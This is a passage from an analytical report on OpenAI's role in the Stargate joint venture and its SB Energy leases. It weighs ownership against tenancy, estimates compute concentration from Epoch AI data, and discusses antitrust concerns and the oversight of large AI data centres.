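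SB Energy also does not control the gas plants the site needs. It said in its prospectus that it did not expect to own or operate them, and that a separate SoftBank affiliate was developing them. Latitude Media reported that nobody had yet financed or built the plants.

### A shareholder's rights and a tenant's rights

An owner of 40 percent of Stargate LLC would normally have had a share of the profits, a vote on major decisions and a claim on the value of the sites, while a tenant can use a site only until the lease ends. OpenAI also owns shares in SB Energy, but it expects to hold only a single-digit percentage after the stock market listing, so it will have little influence as an owner and its bargaining power comes mainly from being the customer.

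| | Reported stake in Stargate LLC | Position at SB Energy in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's equity | $19 billion committed | $500 million invested |
| Ownership | 40 percent | single-digit percentage expected after listing |
| Choice of sites | voting rules unpublished | OpenAI can accept or decline a lease |
| Design | part of OpenAI's operational role | OpenAI, with Nvidia as sole supplier of computing equipment in Ohio |
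| Value of a site after the lease | shared among the venture's owners | remains with SB Energy and its shareholders |
| Main financial obligation | the promised equity | rent, for 20 years in Ohio |

Leasing takes far less money upfront, but it is not necessarily less risky. The owners of a limited liability company can usually lose only what they have paid in or promised, but a tenant owes rent for the whole term, even if it no longer needs the capacity. SB Energy reported about $430 billion of contracted data center revenue, most of it from Ohio, so OpenAI's obligations there probably exceed $215 billion over the life of the leases, more than 11 times its reported equity commitment.

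SB Energy faces the same risk from the other side, and warned investors that it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI". OpenAI is the customer at both Milam County and PORTS-Pike, while SoftBank is to use a campus called Cosmos, according to the business description on Renaissance Capital. In the first half of 2026, SB Energy had no data center in operation and lost $3.2 billion on revenue of $139 million. The loss came largely from changes in the estimated value of its warrants, so it is a poor guide to what the data centers will earn.

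### The joint venture in late 2026

SB Energy filed confidentially for a listing on 22 May 2026 and publicly on 1 September, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026). It hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, partly for the Ohio campus. By 22 October it was considering a delay until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. 金融界 reported that investors had objected to a valuation of about $60 billion that depended on future rent. No report of a completed listing had appeared by early December.

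OpenAI's draft prospectus could show whether the company ever paid into Stargate LLC or is still obliged to. US companies can keep such drafts private until shortly before they begin marketing the shares. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), so the draft may not become public until 2027. It is not known whether the draft mentions Stargate LLC.

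There is no public record of OpenAI paying money into Stargate LLC. The closest thing is the ¥96.3 billion outflow in SoftBank's accounts, but that was SoftBank's money, and SoftBank did not say which company received it. OpenAI may have made a small payment that it had no duty to disclose. A payment near $19 billion is much less likely, because by February 2026 the joint venture had no data centers to spend it on. The partners have not announced that they dissolved the company, so it may still legally exist.

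## Does the deal concentrate computing power?

The joint venture itself has probably not concentrated computing power, because Stargate LLC had no data centers in development by February 2026. OpenAI's leases and cloud contracts do concentrate it to some degree, because they reserve a large and growing amount of compute for one company. They would do so even if OpenAI had never sought a 40 percent stake in the venture.

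Compute is concentrated when a few firms own, use or control a large share of AI computing capacity. Ownership, use and control often lie with different companies, even at a single site. A developer may own the building and a cloud provider the chips, while an AI company has the right to run its models there. Several parties may be able to end that right, including an unpaid landlord, a lender that takes over the site, or a government. A company can therefore use a great deal of compute while owning almost none, which is roughly OpenAI's position.

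### Who owns and uses the Stargate sites?

Two days after the White House event, the Financial Times reported that Stargate would serve only OpenAI, as Shah (2025) relayed in *Stargate artificial intelligence project to exclusively serve OpenAI, FT reports*. According to Gizmodo, one of the newspaper's sources said the intent was "not to become a data centre provider for the world". The partners' own announcement also described the infrastructure as being "for OpenAI". These statements don't prove that a contract barred other users, and Tully (2025), in *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build ‘Stargate’*, thought that Microsoft could apparently rent capacity there too.

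OpenAI is the intended user at all seven sites in the wider Stargate programme. The table draws on *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

| Site | Developer | Owner of the chips | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW |
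| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW |

Several companies are developing the sites, but Oracle would own the chips behind about 8.1 of the 9.6 gigawatts. Epoch AI inferred the chip owners from announcements made in 2025, so the owners may change. Its list also predates OpenAI's leases at PORTS-Pike in Ohio, which would roughly double the total.

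Unlike a lease, a 40 percent stake in the owner of these sites might have given OpenAI a vote on whether to admit other tenants, and would have earned it a share of the profit if a rival moved in. A tenant that turns down space usually has no say in who gets it. OpenAI had planned to expand to 2.1 gigawatts at Abilene but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site.

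Because MGX is state-owned, Abu Dhabi's government would have had an indirect interest in American AI infrastructure. If MGX put in $7 billion of a $45 billion total, its share would have been about 16 percent. That stake could have given MGX votes and information about the sites, but there is no sign that it included a right to use the chips. MGX is not among the chip owners in Epoch AI's survey, and an interest in a dormant company gives it little influence over sites that others own.

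### Who can cut OpenAI off?

Until January 2025, Microsoft had the most power over OpenAI's supply of computing power. It then exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could still win OpenAI's business and would learn of its plans early, but it could no longer leave OpenAI short of chips. In this respect, Stargate came with looser control over compute.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing orders in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That is about 13 times OpenAI's reported commitment to Stargate LLC.

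OpenAI has since spread its purchases widely. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, using chips from AMD, an Nvidia competitor (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026).

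This is a good answer to the worry that one supplier could control OpenAI, but OpenAI itself could still gain too much compute, since each new contract adds to what it can use.

### How much of the world's compute does OpenAI use?

OpenAI has disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI was still using the 1.9 figure in September 2026. To compare developers that use different chips, Epoch AI converts capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed. The table gives its estimates for December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column shows each median as a share of 16 million, Epoch AI's reference estimate of the world's working total.

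| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 percent |

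OpenAI probably had a narrow lead in computing power, but Google DeepMind may well have had more. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install after a sale. If the delay is six months rather than three, the total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to nearly 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) therefore gives a range of 10 to 15 percent for OpenAI's share, and concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world total.

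Stargate sites supplied 15 percent of OpenAI's computing power in late December 2025. Abilene was the only site in operation and had about 255,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI's total was 1.74 million, none of which is known to have been funded by the reported $19 billion.

Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly three times what OpenAI used. OpenAI's leases add to this concentration when Oracle owns the chips, as it does at Abilene.

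Rivals have also built at a similar scale. The largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.48 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's figures of late November 2026. Abilene ranks second by compute (1.02 million H100-equivalents) and third by power (824 megawatts). Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than Abilene but less compute. The largest sites of Meta and Microsoft have about 770,000 H100-equivalents each.

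Abilene's rank depends on the assumption that its last two buildings are running. In September, Oracle had confirmed delivery of only six of the eight. Without the other two, Abilene would have about 764,000 H100-equivalents and fall to fifth place, just behind Microsoft's site in Atlanta.

The future is harder to judge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI has also forecast internally that it will reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The seven Stargate sites could eventually provide about 20 million H100-equivalents, as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

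That comparison exaggerates Stargate's likely share, because most of the sites will not be complete until late 2028. If the world's stock of 20 million doubled every year for three years, it would reach 160 million, and the seven sites would account for about 12 percent of it. If it tripled every year, as it did in 2025, they would account for less than 4 percent. OpenAI's total share would be higher, because it would also have its Ohio leases and other suppliers.

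Epoch AI also worked through a simple scenario in which the two leading developers start with a fifth of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. Growth at this pace seems unlikely to last that long. Once the leaders used most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their capacity only if total spending on data centers and chips, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled every year. Still, the scenario suggests that a moderate share today does little to rule out the leaders holding most of the world's compute by 2030.

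### Could the partners shut out rivals?

The first reason for concern is the number of important suppliers involved. Stargate LLC was to bring together a leading model developer, one of its cloud suppliers, one of its main investors and a state-owned fund, with Nvidia, Microsoft and Arm as technology partners. These companies sell or finance much of what a rival developer needs. They could reserve the newest chips for one another, take the sites that can get power soonest, and use up the money that lenders are willing to risk on AI. Delays and higher prices might be enough to hold back a rival, even if no company refused outright to supply it.

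Madhavi Singh, an antitrust researcher at Yale Law School, made the most detailed version of this argument in her 2025 paper *Stargate or StarGatekeepers?*, according to Tully. Singh found plenty of competition among AI models and applications, but little in the chips and cloud services they run on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 70 percent of cloud services by her figures, and Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip.

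Singh relied on two US statutes. The Clayton Act lets courts block a joint venture that will probably harm competition, even if it has not done so yet. The Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", which Singh applied to ventures that leave a market with fewer independent decision-makers. Oracle, for example, had used lower prices and a flat-fee structure to put pressure on larger cloud companies, and might stop once it had partners to protect. Microsoft might likewise stop designing chips that compete with those of Nvidia and Arm.

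This argument may overstate how closely Stargate tied the companies together. Nvidia, Microsoft and Arm were not among the venture's initial equity funders, although SoftBank owns most of Arm. Tully also noted that the partners were still competing for one another's business, and that OpenAI had gone into data centers partly to depend less on Microsoft. Singh replied that such markets often look competitive at first, but companies later find it more profitable to avoid competing.

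Events since then have mostly gone against her prediction about the joint venture. It has no staff or projects, which makes it a poor means of coordinating prices. Her concern applies better to the Ohio leases, where Nvidia's exclusive supply arrangement shuts AMD out of about 8 gigawatts. That arrangement does not depend on OpenAI's stake in Stargate LLC.

There is some evidence that large customers can crowd out small ones. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report released four days before the White House event, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. One cloud provider had written internally that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers". Another internal document, from 2023, described a growing number of startups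 that a provider could not serve because they needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts.

The FTC staff listed possible effects on access to compute as something to watch, but they did not assess Stargate or accuse anyone of breaking the law. Two commissioners objected to this list. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called the section containing it speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". But Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, agreed that the FTC should stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

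*AI Partnerships and Competition*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that such partnerships help startups compete by giving them capital, infrastructure and customers, and that evidence of harm is limited. This is persuasive for OpenAI, which could not have matched Google's spending from its own revenue. But the companies able to finance AI on this scale are often those that already dominate technology markets, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* points out. SoftBank and MGX were partial exceptions, since neither runs a major cloud business.

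OpenAI's rivals have so far found computing power, sometimes from each other. Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Smaller developers may be worse off. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI thought purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause.

US authorities had not challenged the venture by November 2025, according to Tully. At a Senate hearing on AI that May, Senator Ted Cruz praised the Stargate model and no senator questioned its legality. Singh thought a federal investigation unlikely because the government had backed the project. The lack of a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the venture was harmless.

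### Power, races and oversight

The advocacy group Public Citizen objected to Stargate on the day of its launch. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that the venture would concentrate power in a few companies and further concentrate wealth, even if the partners avoided antitrust enforcement (Public Citizen's *Concerns About New AI Joint Venture From OpenAI, Others*).

The AI safety argument is that if AI systems can do much of the work that now gives people income and influence, the company with the most compute can run more of those systems than anyone else. That company, or a government that controls it, might gain economic or political power that competitors, courts and voters could not easily check. Compute also limits who can train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could need about 2.5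 million H100-equivalents within two years, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

The current figures do not show one company in such a position, since at least two developers have a similar amount of compute. But larger budgets let developers train new models sooner, and in a close race each may cut back on safety testing for fear that a rival will release first. Spreading compute more evenly would limit any single developer's power, but it might add to the pressure to cut testing by bringing more companies into the race. It is hard to say how much Stargate contributed to the race, because rivals had their own reasons to build.

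Developers could try to slow a race by cooperating on safety, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from working together. This is not a strong reason to exempt a venture like Stargate from antitrust law, since companies can share safety research without owning data centers together.

Large sites may also be easier for governments to oversee than many small ones, because they need permits and power connections and their cooling equipment is visible from space. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites accounted for an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and inspectors could visit that many. Local authorities already have some control over construction. Lordstown, for example, has banned future data centers.

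Satellite images can show roughly how many chips a site could run, but not which models OpenAI is training there or whether it has tested them. To find that out, governments would need access to the company's records and the will to use it. The US government may find this harder because it has presented Stargate as a national achievement.
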